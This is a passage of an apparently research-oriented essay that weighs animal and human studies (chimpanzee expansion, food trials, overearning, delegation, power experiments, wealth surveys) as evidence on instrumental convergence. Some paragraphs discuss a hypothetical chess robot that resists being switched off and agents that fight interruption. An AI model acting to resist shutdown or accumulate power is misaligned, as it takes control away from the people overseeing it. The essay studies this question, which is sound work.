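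Competition for mates may also explain why some territory owners defend food they don't need. In another study, male hummingbirds with unlimited food chased only 11% of intruders from other species but 81% of intruders from their own. Both kinds of intruder drank nectar, but only those of the male's own species could compete with him for females.

### What the Ngogo chimpanzees gained

Chimpanzees defend territory in groups and sometimes kill their neighbours, at some risk to themselves. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* reports that fighting between groups kills 69 to 287 of every 100,000 chimpanzees a year. At those rates, a community of 154 would lose a member roughly every two to nine years.

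The Ngogo chimpanzee community in Uganda's Kibale National Park had 154 members in early 2010, which is extremely large for the species. Between 1998 and 2008, its members killed 21 chimpanzees from neighbouring groups, 13 of them in an area to the northeast. In 2009, they moved into that area, which enlarged their territory by 6.4 square kilometres, or 22%.

*Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (Wood, Watts and colleagues, 2025) compares the three years before the expansion with the three years after it. Births rose from 15 to 37, and an infant's chance of dying before age three fell from 41% to 8%. At the earlier rates, a female who lived to 50 would have 2.2 offspring that survived to age three, compared with 7.4 at the later rates.

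Wood and colleagues think the chimpanzees benefited from having more land rather than from better harvests, because the share of trees bearing fruit was no higher in the three years after the expansion than in the three years before. Infants may also have been safer because there were fewer neighbours left to kill them. If so, some of the benefit came from weakening rivals and would have occurred even without the extra land. The comparison covers only one community and one expansion, and the estimate for infant deaths is imprecise, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

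The sequence of events is strong evidence that rivals had been limiting the community's territory, but much weaker evidence of how much land the chimpanzees would have taken without resistance. Their gain of only 22% doesn't show that this was enough for them, because they still had other neighbours and a larger territory takes longer to patrol.

Expanding a territory also creates new demand for land. Once the population grows by 22%, each chimpanzee has no more land than before. The community kept growing, to as many as 207 members, but *Female chimpanzees avoid inbreeding even in the presence of substantial bisexual philopatry* reports that it split into two groups in 2018. The first signs of the split had appeared in 2015. A group's territory may therefore stop growing because its members can't stay together, even when its neighbours are weak.

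*Intercommunity interactions and killings in central chimpanzees* cites a comparison in which communities with more males and denser populations killed more often. But the number of males doesn't fully explain these attacks. The Rekambo community in Gabon had only seven or eight adult males, yet it killed 0.8 neighbours a year, more than any other long-studied community except Ngogo, which killed about 1.4.

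### What storing and fighting reveal about purpose

Field observers can learn what a store or territory does for its owner and what makes the owner take more or less, but it is much harder for them to learn what the animal is trying to achieve. The Ngogo males fathered the community's infants, so they shared in the reproductive benefits of the killings. But the first attacks came more than a decade before the births, and the birth records contain no evidence that a male attacked a neighbour in order to have more children.

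Storing food can likewise prepare an animal for winter even if the animal doesn't know winter is coming. *Responses of coal tits (Periparus ater) to aversive food* notes that black-capped chickadees hoard more when the days get shorter, and that biologists know relatively little about how such birds decide whether to store an item. The zoologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised red squirrels on liquid food, in cages with nothing to dig in. When he gave them nuts, the squirrels tried to bury them in the solid floor. They had never been short of food or dug up a nut, so they probably weren't planning to eat the nuts later.

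For a squirrel like this, burying nuts may be closer to a final goal than an instrumental one, even though storing food helped its ancestors survive and reproduce. Bees, birds and rodents evolved storing separately, which is good evidence that reserves are useful to very different creatures. It is weaker evidence that an animal that can reason about the future will decide to build up reserves. When a squirrel stops storing may also depend more on past winters than on how much it expects to need.

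Experiments can separate habit from planning better than field observation can. In a study published in 2007, Caroline Raby and colleagues taught western scrub-jays to expect breakfast in one compartment of their cage but not in another. When the researchers unexpectedly let them store food in the evening, the birds put more of it in the compartment where they had learned to expect no breakfast. The jays seem to have planned for the next morning, but the experiment doesn't show whether they could plan for a whole winter.

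## What happens when natural limits on supply are removed

In the wild, food usually runs out, rots or escapes before an animal has more than it can use. Making food plentiful and easy to reach therefore tests whether an animal has a built-in stopping point. If it has one, it may take somewhat more than before but should then stop. If only scarcity was limiting it, it should keep taking food for as long as the supply lasts.

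### Giant eggs and beer bottles

In the mid-twentieth century, the zoologist Niko Tinbergen offered nesting birds artificial eggs. Oystercatchers preferred a giant egg to their own, although it was far too big for them to sit on properly. They also preferred a clutch of five eggs to their usual three. The giant egg is a supernormal stimulus, an artificial object or food that triggers a response more strongly than the natural thing the response evolved for.

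Oystercatchers' preference for bigger eggs probably did them no harm before Tinbergen's experiment. The birds' bodies limited how big their eggs could be, so very large eggs were scarce and there was no selection pressure for an upper limit in the preference itself. But the experiment tested which egg a bird chose, and choosing the biggest egg is different from trying to collect as many as possible.

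Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, reported that male jewel beetles in Australia tried to mate with beer bottles. They suggested that the colour of the glass and the light reflecting off its small bumps attracted the beetles. According to KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013), they put four bottles on open ground, and two had attracted beetles within 30 minutes. Six males mounted the bottles in all, and all six stayed until the researchers removed them. The researchers also found another male clinging to a bottle while ants bit his genitals.

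Six beetles is a small sample, and nobody knows how long they would have stayed. But their behavior looks more like a lack of satiation than the oystercatchers' choice does. A male with a female presumably stops when mating is complete or when she moves away, and a bottle provides neither cue. The beetle also seems to have no mechanism that makes it give up after a long time without success.

### Predators whose prey can't escape

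Predators sometimes kill far more than they can eat. The zoologist Hans Kruuk discussed this in 1972 as "surplus killing". Stuart, in *The incidence of surplus killing by Panthera pardus and Felis caracal*, quotes his definition, which covers kills from which neither the predator nor its offspring or social group eats anything. The International Wolf Center's *What is surplus killing, and why do wolves do it?* describes two wolves in Sweden that killed 40 reindeer in two weeks, eight of them in one night of heavy snow. The tracks suggested that most of the reindeer hadn't tried to run. In Idaho, wolves killed 70 sheep on one farm in one night.

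Kruuk's explanation was that a full stomach probably stops a predator from searching and hunting, but not from killing prey right in front of it. A wolf that has eaten will normally lie down rather than set off after another reindeer. But if reindeer are standing around it in deep snow, it can kill more without having to search or hunt.

A predator may also gain from killing more than it needs that day. Wildlife Online's *Does surplus killing represent a waste of energy for foxes?* argues that the behaviour evolved because food is unpredictable, and that it is wasteful only if the fox cannot return for its prey. If a dead chicken provides 1,000 kcal and killing it uses 5 kcal, the fox gains energy on average from an extra kill when it has more than a 0.5% chance of eating it later. In a henhouse, the farmer usually removes the bodies, so what looks like senseless killing could be an interrupted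 attempt to store food.

How many animals a predator kills depends on the prey's defences as well as the predator's appetite. Short, Kinnear and Robley (2002), in *Surplus killing by introduced predators in Australia*, collected cases of foxes killing large numbers of native mammals and birds, and treated them as evidence that the native animals had ineffective defences. Europeans brought foxes to Australia in the nineteenth century, so the native animals had little time to adapt. Foxes elsewhere presumably kill less because their prey escapes more easily. Surplus killing therefore mainly shows that a scarcity of catchable prey had been limiting the number of kills, while satiation still limits how much a predator eats and how far it travels for food.

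### Rats with a supermarket diet

Laboratory rats usually have as much chow as they want, and most don't become extremely fat, so unlimited food alone is not enough to make a rat overeat badly. In 1976, the psychologists Anthony Sclafani and Deleri Springer gave adult rats chow plus supermarket foods, including cookies, salami, cheese, marshmallows and peanut butter. Over 60 days, these rats gained more than three times as much weight as rats that had only chow. Both groups had as much food as they could eat, so the type of food must have made the difference.

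Variety is part of the reason. An animal tires of a food it has just eaten much faster than it tires of food in general, which is why people who can't finish their potatoes can still eat pudding. In the 1980s, Barbara Rolls and colleagues found that people ate about 60% more calories in a four-course meal when the courses differed than when they were all the same. This tendency was probably useful to our ancestors, because a varied diet provides more vitamins and minerals.

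Choice doesn't always lead to overeating, however. Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues (2025), in *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, cite early experiments in which chickens, pigs and rats grew at least as well when they could choose among several foods as when they got a prepared feed. Rats seem to feed themselves fairly well from simple ingredients, but much worse when the fat, sugar and salt are already combined.

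### Trials of ultra-processed food

Ultra-processed foods, such as fizzy drinks, crisps and many ready meals, are industrial products made largely from extracted ingredients and additives. According to ABC News' *Is it the food or how it's processed?* (2026), they make up more than half of the American diet. People who eat more of them tend to be heavier, but they also differ in many other ways, so researchers have run randomised trials.

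In the best-known experiment, reported in *Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019), 20 adults lived in a research hospital for four weeks. They spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two weeks on an unprocessed one, in random order. The researchers matched the meals served on the two diets for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and told participants to eat as much or as little as they wanted. People ate 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet, and gained 0.9 kg on it but lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed one.

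The participants still left much of their food uneaten. Each had access to an average of roughly 5,400 kcal a day, about twice what they needed. They ate a little under 3,000 kcal a day on the ultra-processed diet and about 2,500 on the unprocessed one. Their intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 kcal each day, and in the second week the gap between the diets was 459 kcal a day. If the gap kept shrinking at the rate seen over the two weeks, it would close after about five weeks, but two weeks of data are far too little to rely on for that projection.

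The UPDATE trial (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025, *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*) lasted longer and took place in people's homes. The researchers delivered free food to 55 hospital staff in England, all of whom were overweight and already got at least half their calories from ultra-processed food. Participants received about 4,000 kcal of food a day and could eat as much of it as they liked. The ultra-processed and minimally processed diets each lasted eight weeks and followed the British government's advice on healthy eating.

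| | Minimally processed diet | Ultra-processed diet |
|---|---|---|
| Change in body weight | −2.06% | −1.05% |
| Change in reported intake from usual diet | −504 kcal a day | −290 kcal a day |
| Daily energy deficit estimated from body composition | 290 kcal | 120 kcal |

Free and nearly unlimited ultra-processed food therefore led to slight weight loss. This shows that people can have far more food than they need and still eat less than before. It isn't evidence that ultra-processed food is slimming, because the participants were switching from a worse diet and received unusually healthy ultra-processed foods. Participants recorded what they ate themselves, so the calorie figures are less reliable than Hall's, but the weight measurements are consistent with them. Twelve people dropped out, none while on the ultra-processed diet, perhaps because they liked its flavours more.

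Not every trial has found a difference in how much people eat. *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake* describes one by Preston and colleagues in which 43 young men followed each diet for three weeks at home. Their energy intake didn't differ significantly between diets, though the researchers had no objective check on whether the men ate only the food provided.

### Why people ate more

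The participants in Hall's trial rated the two diets as about equally pleasant, although people might be expected to find ultra-processed food unusually delicious if it is a supernormal stimulus. They also reported similar hunger and fullness on both diets. They seem to have eaten until they felt equally full, which took more calories on the ultra-processed diet.

One likely reason people ate more on the ultra-processed diet is that its solid food contained about 85% more energy per gram. The two diets had the same energy density only if drinks were counted, and drinks do little to make people feel full. Participants also ate the ultra-processed food faster, by about 17 kcal a minute, so they may have eaten a lot of it before they began to feel full. A third possibility is that people eat until they have had a certain amount of protein. Participants ate almost exactly the same amount of protein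 on both diets, and since the ultra-processed diet contained a slightly smaller proportion of it, they would have had to eat more food to get that amount. Hall and colleagues calculated that this could explain at most about half of the effect.

In *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025) gave 41 people two diets that were both almost entirely ultra-processed. One diet had textures that people eat slowly, and the other had textures that they eat quickly. People ate 369 kcal a day less on the slow diet, and the difference lasted for the full two weeks. The fast diet also contained more fat, but the researchers found that differences in nutrients didn't account for the result. So much of the apparent effect of processing could come from how little chewing the food needs.

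Brunstrom and colleagues went back to the data from Hall's trial and looked at which parts of each meal people had chosen. Leaving out drinks and snacks, people ate 57% more food by weight on the unprocessed diet but took in 330 kcal a day less, because they ate so much fruit and vegetables. Brunstrom and colleagues think that people were partly seeking vitamins and minerals, and filled up on low-calorie food in the process. They also found that people ate more calories in meals that combined fat and carbohydrate. If x is the carbohydrate share of the energy that comes from fat and carbohydrate together, their measure of this is

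blend = 1 − |2x − 1|.

A food with equal energy from each scores 1, and one with 90% from carbohydrate scores 0.2. The ultra-processed foods that people ate at lunch averaged 0.65, compared with 0.43 for the unprocessed ones.

Some researchers doubt that processing itself is to blame. In June 2026, Faidon Magkos, Eric Robinson and Ciarán Forde argued in the journal *Science* that the trials don't separate processing from texture, energy density and other features of the food. Ball (2026), in *What if we've got ultra-processed foods wrong?*, reports that they also suggested people lost weight on unprocessed diets partly because the food was unfamiliar. This fits poorly with Hall's trial, where participants rated the diets as about equally familiar. There is also some evidence of a difference that nutrients don't explain. Dolan (2026), in *Even when calories and nutrients match*, describes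 a trial in which an ultra-processed meal raised insulin more than a whole-food meal with nearly identical nutrients. But a rise in insulin after one meal doesn't show that people would go on to eat more.

Speed, softness and energy density all get more calories into the stomach before the body registers them, so it matters less for the question of stopping points which one is the main cause. People do have a signal to stop eating, but it depends on cues such as chewing and volume, which reflected energy content more accurately when food was tough and bulky.

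### Drugs that strengthen the stop signal

After a meal, the gut releases a hormone called GLP-1, which acts on the brain and slows stomach emptying. The hormone disappears from the blood within minutes, but drugs such as semaglutide, which act on the same receptor on cells, last for days. In a trial of 1,961 adults published in 2021, people who took semaglutide for 68 weeks lost about 15% of their body weight, compared with about 2% for those who took a placebo.

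Corby Martin and colleagues measured the effect on eating more directly in a trial published in 2025. They randomly assigned 114 adults to a placebo, to liraglutide (an older GLP-1 drug) or to tirzepatide, which acts on the receptors for GLP-1 and a second gut hormone. After three weeks, the researchers served a lunch at which people could eat as much as they wanted. Compared with the placebo group, people on tirzepatide had cut their intake at this meal by about 525 kcal, slightly more than the daily difference between the two diets in Hall's trial. People on tirzepatide also reported less hunger and fewer cravings, but no more deliberate restraint in what they ate.

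The drugs are good evidence that satiation is a separate mechanism, which an outside intervention can strengthen without much changing a person's other goals, knowledge or abilities. They don't make food scarcer, more expensive or harder to reach, and they don't seem to work by improving self-control. They act on receptors people already have, which also counts against the idea that people who overeat simply lack a stop signal. Part of the effect may come from nausea, which is common, but nausea alone wouldn't obviously explain why people report fewer cravings.

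The change lasts only as long as the treatment. In SURMOUNT-4, another trial of tirzepatide, people lost an average of 20.9% of their weight in 36 weeks. Researchers then switched half of them to a placebo without telling them. Over the next year, this group's weight rose by 14%, while those who stayed on the drug lost another 5.5%. Someone who began at 100 kg would have dropped to about 79 kg, then risen to 90 kg on the placebo or fallen to 75 kg on the drug.

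The drugs may also weaken other appetites. Christian Hendershot and colleagues (2025) gave low doses of semaglutide or a placebo to 48 adults with alcohol problems. After about two months, those on semaglutide drank less in a laboratory test and reported less craving for alcohol. If larger trials confirm this, part of the stop signal isn't specific to food. It is unknown whether it extends to wants unrelated to eating or drinking, such as money or status.

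### Why weight gain levels off

A day's pay in a rich country buys far more calories than anyone could eat, yet people don't gain weight indefinitely. One reason, separate from appetite, is that a heavier body uses more energy, so a fixed increase in eating leads to a new, higher weight at which intake and use are equal again. A common rule of thumb is that every extra 24 kcal a day eventually adds about 1 kg. Someone who permanently ate an extra 508 kcal a day, the increase seen in Hall's trial, would therefore gain about 21 kg over several years and then stop.

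The levelling off alone doesn't show satiation, because it would happen even to a person who never felt full. The better evidence is that intake stays moderate. A person with no stopping point would not stop at an extra 500 kcal a day and leave more than 2,000 kcal uneaten. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?*, another analysis of the meals in Hall's trial, found that people are sensitive to the calories in energy-rich meals, so they don't eat the same weight of food whatever it contains.

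Rich food therefore seems to have raised the stopping point rather than removed it. This fits the weak upper limit in the models of fat reserves. The higher stopping point still does a lot of harm, because a small daily excess adds up to a large change in weight.

### Working for more chocolate than anyone can eat

Feeling full ends a meal, but it doesn't necessarily stop people from working for more food or money. Christopher Hsee and colleagues studied this in *Overearning* (2013). For five minutes, participants could either listen to pleasant music or earn chocolate by pressing a key to hear a harsh noise. High earners had to hear the noise 20 times for each piece, and low earners 120 times. Afterwards, participants could eat the chocolate they had earned but couldn't take any home.

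HuffPost reports that both groups listened to the noise for about the same length of time, although a person who works only until she has enough should stop much sooner when each chocolate takes less work. The high earners earned 10.74 chocolates on average and ate only 4.26. They had expected to eat even fewer, 3.75, which they could have earned with about 35% of the work. *Overearning* calls this "mindless accumulation", meaning that people worked until they felt tired rather than until they had enough.

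Earning a little extra would have been sensible, since people can't be sure how hungry they will be, and participants did eat slightly more than predicted. Earning two and a half times as much as they ate is harder to justify. Some may have pressed the key because they were bored or thought the researchers wanted them to. Five minutes of noise is also a small sacrifice, so the experiment can't show what people would do over years of work.

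The surplus chocolates were useless, which makes this odd evidence for instrumental convergence. An agent that gathered resources purely as a means would have stopped at about four. The participants kept going because they had stopped asking what the chocolate was for, which is roughly the opposite of the reason in Omohundro's argument. Earning money usually helps people later, so a habit of continuing until tired may work well enough in ordinary life, particularly for people who earn too little to end up with more than they can use. Like the male beetle, the high earners had a response that suited their usual circumstances and no internal signal to end it when those circumstances changed. Their appetite for eating the chocolate was still limited, and they left more than half of it behind.

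## Experiments on keeping control and on being interrupted

Hoarding food and earning too much chocolate are forms of resource accumulation. Instrumental convergence also predicts that agents will resist interruption, as Omohundro's chess robot does when someone tries to switch it off. Psychologists have interrupted people during puzzles since the 1920s, and economists have more recently measured how much money people will give up to keep the right to make a decision.

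### Going back to an unfinished task

In 1928, the psychologist Maria Ovsiankina reported an experiment in which she gave 28 people a series of small tasks and interrupted some of the tasks. When free to do as they liked, people resumed the interrupted tasks, or showed signs of wanting to, 91% of the time. *Interruption, recall and resumption* (Ghibellini and Meier, 2025) combined her results with those of 20 later publications and found an average resumption rate of 67%. Leaving out Ovsiankina's study barely changes the average. The rates in individual publications range from 36% to 100%.

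The better-known Zeigarnik effect, the claim that people remember unfinished tasks better than finished ones, has much weaker support. Across 38 publications, people recalled about as many interrupted tasks as completed ones (a ratio of 0.99). People may want to resume a task without remembering it. In a 1969 study, some patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, which severely damages memory, went back to a puzzle they couldn't recall starting. But they had 20 minutes to fill, so they may just have been bored.

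Boredom is also a problem for the average rate of 67%. Ghibellini and Meier compare it with a "chance rate" of 50%, but there is no reason to expect somebody left alone with a half-finished puzzle to resume it exactly half the time. They acknowledge that a baseline is hard to calculate and treat the 67% as indicative. Studies that gave people something else to do are more convincing. In 1933, Wera Mahler found that people reliably returned to their interrupted tasks even when they could choose an interesting alternative. Other researchers found that people resumed less often when the alternative resembled the original task, which suggests that a similar task can partly satisfy the same wish.

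The largest study, by Max Birk and colleagues (2020), came closest to testing resistance to interruption. The researchers interrupted 875 people playing an online game with a message that reported a network problem and told them to wait 60 seconds. Players could dismiss the message and carry on, and about 74% resumed the game. Ignoring an instruction to wait is a mild form of resistance, though doing so carried no penalty. Unlike the chess robot, which acts in advance to prevent an interruption, the players reacted to one that had already happened.

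In a 1982 experiment, Kenneth McGraw and Jirina Fiala found that students were less likely to return to an interrupted jigsaw puzzle if they knew they would be paid for taking part. McGraw and Fiala concluded that the payment had replaced the goal of finishing the puzzle with the goal of taking part, which the students had already achieved. If so, people resist leaving a task partly because they want to finish it for its own sake, and someone who does it only as a means of getting paid may be happy to leave it once the payment is secure.

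### Refusing to delegate

People often keep control of a decision even when handing it over would earn them more. In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) paired a "principal" with an "agent" to choose one of many projects. The projects looked identical at first, and each player could put in effort to raise the chance of finding out what the projects were worth. The principal began with the right to choose, but could delegate it to the agent before either put in effort. Whoever lacked the right could only make a recommendation.

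An invented example shows why a principal might delegate. Suppose she gets 40 points from her favourite project, 35 from the agent's favourite, and 10 if neither player learns the projects' values. The player in charge puts in 9 points of effort and has a 60% chance of learning the values, while the other puts in 1 point and has a 20% chance. If the principal stays in charge, she gets 40 points 60% of the time. Another 8% of the time, only the agent is informed, so she follows his recommendation and gets 35. Including the times when neither is informed, she averages 30 points, or 21 after subtracting her effort. If she delegates, she averages 27.4 points, or 26.4 after her effort. She does better because the agent puts in most of the effort and wants nearly the same thing. If his favourite project gave her only 20 points, she would do better to stay in charge.

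In the experiment, principals delegated in only about 40% of the cases where it would have raised their expected earnings. They didn't underestimate how hard the agents would work. They seem to have disliked being overruled, which happened when both players were informed and the agent chose his own favourite project. An overruled principal earned the same from the project as one who had delegated and learned nothing, but was significantly less likely to delegate in the next round. Fehr and colleagues suggest that people want to avoid regretting a choice they could have made themselves, and that similar motives may lead politicians to stay in power too long.

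Control also affected how hard people worked. Players in charge put in more effort than would have maximised their earnings, while between 30% and 50% of subordinates put in none, although a little effort would almost always have earned them more. Some people who lack control apparently withdraw rather than try to get it back.

### Putting a price on control

The delegation game shows that principals gave up money, but some of them may have done so because they disliked the risk of relying on the agent. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz (2014) designed an experiment to separate the value of control from people's attitudes to risk. It worked roughly as follows, with invented numbers for one principal:

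1. The principal chooses a project and how much effort she would put in if she kept control. Effort sets the chance of success, so she is in effect choosing a gamble, such as a 60% chance of 200 points.
2. She then states the lowest effort from the agent at which she would let him decide. Suppose she requires enough effort to give her an 80% chance of 180 points. She gets control if the agent's effort falls short of this and loses it otherwise, so it is in her interest to name the point at which she really is indifferent.
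3. Later, she sees the same two gambles again, but now neither player controls them. For each, she states the smallest certain payment she would accept instead.

Suppose a principal would accept 110 points for the first gamble and 132 for the second. She was indifferent between them when the first came with control, so control itself must have been worth 22 points to her, or 20% of the value of the first gamble. The average premium in the experiment was about 17%, and most principals valued control positively. Their attitude to risk can't easily explain this, because it affected both stages. Principals also didn't have to guess how hard the agent would work, since they stated how much work they required.

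David Owens and colleagues (2014) found a similar premium with a simpler choice. People could bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Based on their own estimates of who would get it right, they would have maximized their expected earnings by betting on themselves 56% of the time, but they did so 65% of the time. On average, they gave up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to keep control.

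People may also feel that a gamble is more likely to pay off when they are in charge, even if they know the odds. Part of the premium would then come from this mistake, which economists call an illusion of control, rather than from a liking for control itself. The premium also varies with the situation. In a later experiment, teams that reached decisions smoothly placed little or no value on control beyond its usefulness, while teams that argued placed a very high value on it.

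### What people take when chance gives them power

Powerful people might behave badly because power changed what they could do, or because greedy people are more likely to seek power. Experimenters can rule out the second explanation by assigning power at random. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues did this in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015) with 478 students at a Swiss business school, 162 of whom became leaders with either one follower or three. By default, a leader received 220 points and each follower 190. Leaders could give up 10 points to help their followers, or take 50 extra points and reduce their followers' combined points by 60. Some leaders could also take 150 extra points and reduce their followers' combined points by 180.

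Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, in *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019), used the same payoffs with 149 leaders at another European university. Before choosing, the leaders answered questions about moral dilemmas, which might have made them more careful.

| Leader's position | Most the leader could take | Resulting loss to each follower | Took extra points (Bendahan) | Took extra points (Giurge) |
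|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 follower, 3 options | 50 | 60 | 39% | 24% |
| 3 followers, 3 options | 50 | 20 | 61% | 26% |
| 1 follower, 4 options | 150 | 180 | 59% | 53% |
| 3 followers, 4 options | 150 | 60 | 78% | 47% |

The fourth option made leaders more likely to take extra points in both experiments, but having more followers did so only in the first. Even that effect may not have come from having power over more people. The total loss was the same whether a leader had one follower or three, and a leader may find it easier to take 20 points from each of three people than 60 from one. The effect of the fourth option is also somewhat uncertain, because it was no longer significant when Giurge and colleagues included 14 leaders whose sessions were too small to guarantee anonymity. They suggest that leaders may behave less selfishly when they can tell who their followers are.

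These results partly support the limited-capability reply. Some leaders who took nothing extra with three options would probably have taken something with four, so their restraint depended on what was available. But many others held back when taking more was certain to succeed and nobody could punish them. In the first experiment, about 61% of the leaders with the least power and 22% of those with the most did this. The chance of success, p in the rule for when to try for power, was 1 for all of them, so it can't explain why they refused. They may have cared about their followers or about fairness, or the gain may have been too small to tempt them.

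Bendahan and colleagues think power itself weakens people's scruples. In their model, a leader's discomfort grows in proportion to how far she goes beyond what others consider acceptable. If each extra point brings her more discomfort than pleasure, she takes none. Offering her more points doesn't change this unless power also reduces her discomfort.

But discomfort might not be proportional to the amount taken. Suppose breaking the norm at all feels as bad to a leader as losing 100 points. She will refuse 50 points and accept 150, although her scruples haven't changed. The choices in the second experiment fit this explanation fairly well. When the maximum was 50 points, about 25% of leaders took them. When it was 150, 29% took exactly 50 and another 22% took 150, so most of the increase in the share of leaders who took points came from those who chose the larger amount.

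In another experiment, Bendahan and colleagues followed 168 leaders through 15 decisions. They asked all participants, before anyone knew who would lead, what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% chose the selfish option. They then gave a random group of leaders two more followers after the fifth decision and a fourth option after the tenth. Among leaders who had rejected the selfish option, 47% of those whose power stayed the same never took extra points in the last ten decisions, compared with 19% of those who gained power. Leaders who scored higher on an honesty questionnaire took less at first, but honesty didn't noticeably protect them from the effect of gaining power. This fits Carlsmith's doubt that scruples that work at ordinary levels of power would survive a large increase in power.

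It is uncertain how far these results apply outside the laboratory. In the single-decision experiment in Switzerland, 50 points were worth about $2.80 and 150 about $8.40, and the session took around 15 minutes. Leaders in the longer experiment earned $59 on average, so their choices are harder to dismiss as a game. But real embezzlers gain far more, do far more harm and risk prison, so we can't tell from the experiments whether people in that position would take a larger or smaller share of what was available. The leaders were also mostly business students in their early twenties, who may be unusually comfortable maximising their earnings.

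The experimenters also gave the leaders their power, and the leaders couldn't use their winnings to gain more followers or options. The experiments therefore show how people use power they already have, but not whether they would use it to get more.

### Wanting power and wanting to be left alone

Joris Lammers and colleagues (2016) distinguished wanting power for influence over others from wanting it for autonomy, meaning freedom from others' influence. Across nine studies in Europe, the United States and India, people wanted power more when they thought of it as autonomy, but not when they thought of it as influence. Gaining autonomy reduced their desire for power, but gaining influence didn't.

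*Power and Choice* treats power over other people and the freedom to choose for oneself as two ways of satisfying the same need for control. People who lack one therefore want more of the other, and once they have one, gaining the other adds less. This looks like satiation, and it would help explain why most people who are reasonably free don't try to control everyone else.

The leaders' behavior in the random-power experiments doesn't contradict this, because none of them had asked to lead. A person who doesn't want followers may still take money from them when given the chance. The autonomy studies relied largely on what people said they wanted, which may not show how much they would give up to get it.

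Even if autonomy does satisfy people, this gives us less reason to expect them to accept interruption than to expect them to stop accumulating power, because people lose autonomy when somebody stops or overrules them. A person who has enough autonomy may want no more power and still fight hard to keep the autonomy she has, like the easily satisfied agent that becomes dangerous only when somebody threatens it.

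How hard an agent fights to keep control also depends on whether it values control as a final goal or an instrumental one. Somebody who values control only as a means should give it up whenever another arrangement serves her goals better, so she would have delegated in all the cases where the principals lost money by refusing to. If she values control for its own sake, she will hold on to it for longer, but she may still give it up for enough in return. For example, a principal with a 17% premium would give up a gamble worth 100 points to her, and the control that came with it, for anything worth more than 117 points.

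The chess robot, by contrast, does not value control for its own sake and would let someone else make its decisions if that meant more chess. But if it expects never to play again once switched off, no payment will persuade it to accept being switched off, because chess is the only thing it would spend the payment on.

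## How much wealth and power people want, and what the richest do

The experiments on power and control involved small sums, so they are weak evidence about whether people would stop at a million dollars or a billion. Psychologists have asked people about sums that large, and economists have studied what the rich do with their money.

### Choosing a lottery prize

*How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?* (Bain, 2022) describes a survey of about 8,000 people in 33 countries that Bain ran with a fellow psychologist, Renata Bongiorno. Participants imagined their "absolutely ideal life", whether or not they could achieve it, and chose how much money they wanted in it. The researchers presented the amounts as lottery prizes, all with the same odds, so that participants wouldn't worry about long hours or risky investments. The prizes rose in tenfold steps from $10,000 to $100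 billion, enough to make the winner the richest person in the world at the time.

In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Bain reports that under 25% of people chose the maximum of $100 billion. Everyone should have chosen it if wants were unlimited, as economics textbooks often assume. The share ranged from 8% to 39% across countries, with Indonesia near the top and the United Kingdom below 20%. In most countries the majority chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia the majority chose $1 million or less. The maximum was more popular among younger people, and in countries where people accept inequality and put more weight on group life. China was an exception, according to Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?*, because few people there chose the maximum.

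Limited capability can't easily explain these answers, because the larger prizes took no more effort or luck to win. Diminishing returns aren't enough to explain them either. Someone who values money by its logarithm always prefers more of it, so she should choose $100 billion. A person who chose $10 million may have thought that more would add nothing or do harm, perhaps by attracting kidnappers or spoiling friendships. Or she may have named the amount her ideal life would need rather than the most she would accept.

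Respondents also had nothing at stake when they answered, and people imagine large sums poorly. At $10,000 a day, $10 million lasts less than three years and $100 billion lasts about 27,000. Someone who thinks of both as "very rich" may have little reason to prefer one to the other. Limited wants can also add up to an enormous total. Eight billion people with $10 million each would own $80,000 trillion, far more than all the wealth in the world.

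American surveys between 1975 and 1991 asked people which of ten goods, including a second car and a vacation home, they had and which they wanted. The economist Richard Easterlin concluded that people's wants grew as fast as their incomes, so that they always wanted about two more goods than they had. *Are people's economic wants insatiable?* (Bain and Bongiorno, 2024) reanalysed the answers of all 11,865 participants and found that about a third had no unfulfilled wants, and that richer people had fewer unfulfilled wants. Reviewers fairly objected that ten goods can't cover everything people might want, since somebody with all ten may want a yacht, but the objection applies equally to Easterlin's conclusion. When the same surveys asked more generally about wealth, only about half of the participants wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average.

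### Ideal lives that end

In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues asked 2,392 people in nine countries and regions how much health, happiness, freedom, pleasure and self-esteem they would ideally have. On scales from 0 to 100, the average answers were mostly between 70 and 80. More than a third of people chose the maximum for health, but fewer than one in ten did for happiness. The average ideal IQ was about 123, where 100 is the population average. A second survey in 27 countries gave similar results.

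Some of this moderation has little to do with satiation. The top of the happiness scale meant never being sad, so someone who would want to grieve for a dead parent would choose less. The IQ answers are more relevant to instrumental convergence, because intelligence helps with almost any goal, yet people asked for only a moderate amount. But a diagram beside the question labelled 130 as "above average" and 160 as "exceptionally gifted", which may have drawn answers towards the middle.

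Hornsey and colleagues also asked how long people wanted to live. The median answer was 90 years if they would age normally and 120 if a pill kept them young forever. Only 29.3% wanted to live forever even with the pill. Fear of frailty therefore seems to explain part of the 90-year limit, but most people still chose a finite lifespan when they would stay young. In places influenced by traditions such as Buddhism and Confucianism, the median with the pill was 100, compared with 150 elsewhere.

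People who want a finite lifespan still have strong reason to resist dying sooner. Someone of 40 who wants to live to 120 would lose 80 years by dying now. At most, her answer suggests that she would accept death at 120. Even that is doubtful, because the participants were about 40 on average and might want another decade once they reached their ideal age.

### How a minority could end up in charge

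People with unlimited wants could hold far more than their share of power if they try harder to get it. Suppose a million people start at the bottom of a hierarchy with five promotions, and 20% of them have unlimited wants. At each promotion, a person with unlimited wants has a 20% chance of moving up, and anyone else has a 10% chance.

| Promotions won | People with unlimited wants | Everyone else | Share with unlimited wants |
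|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200,000 | 800,000 | 20% |
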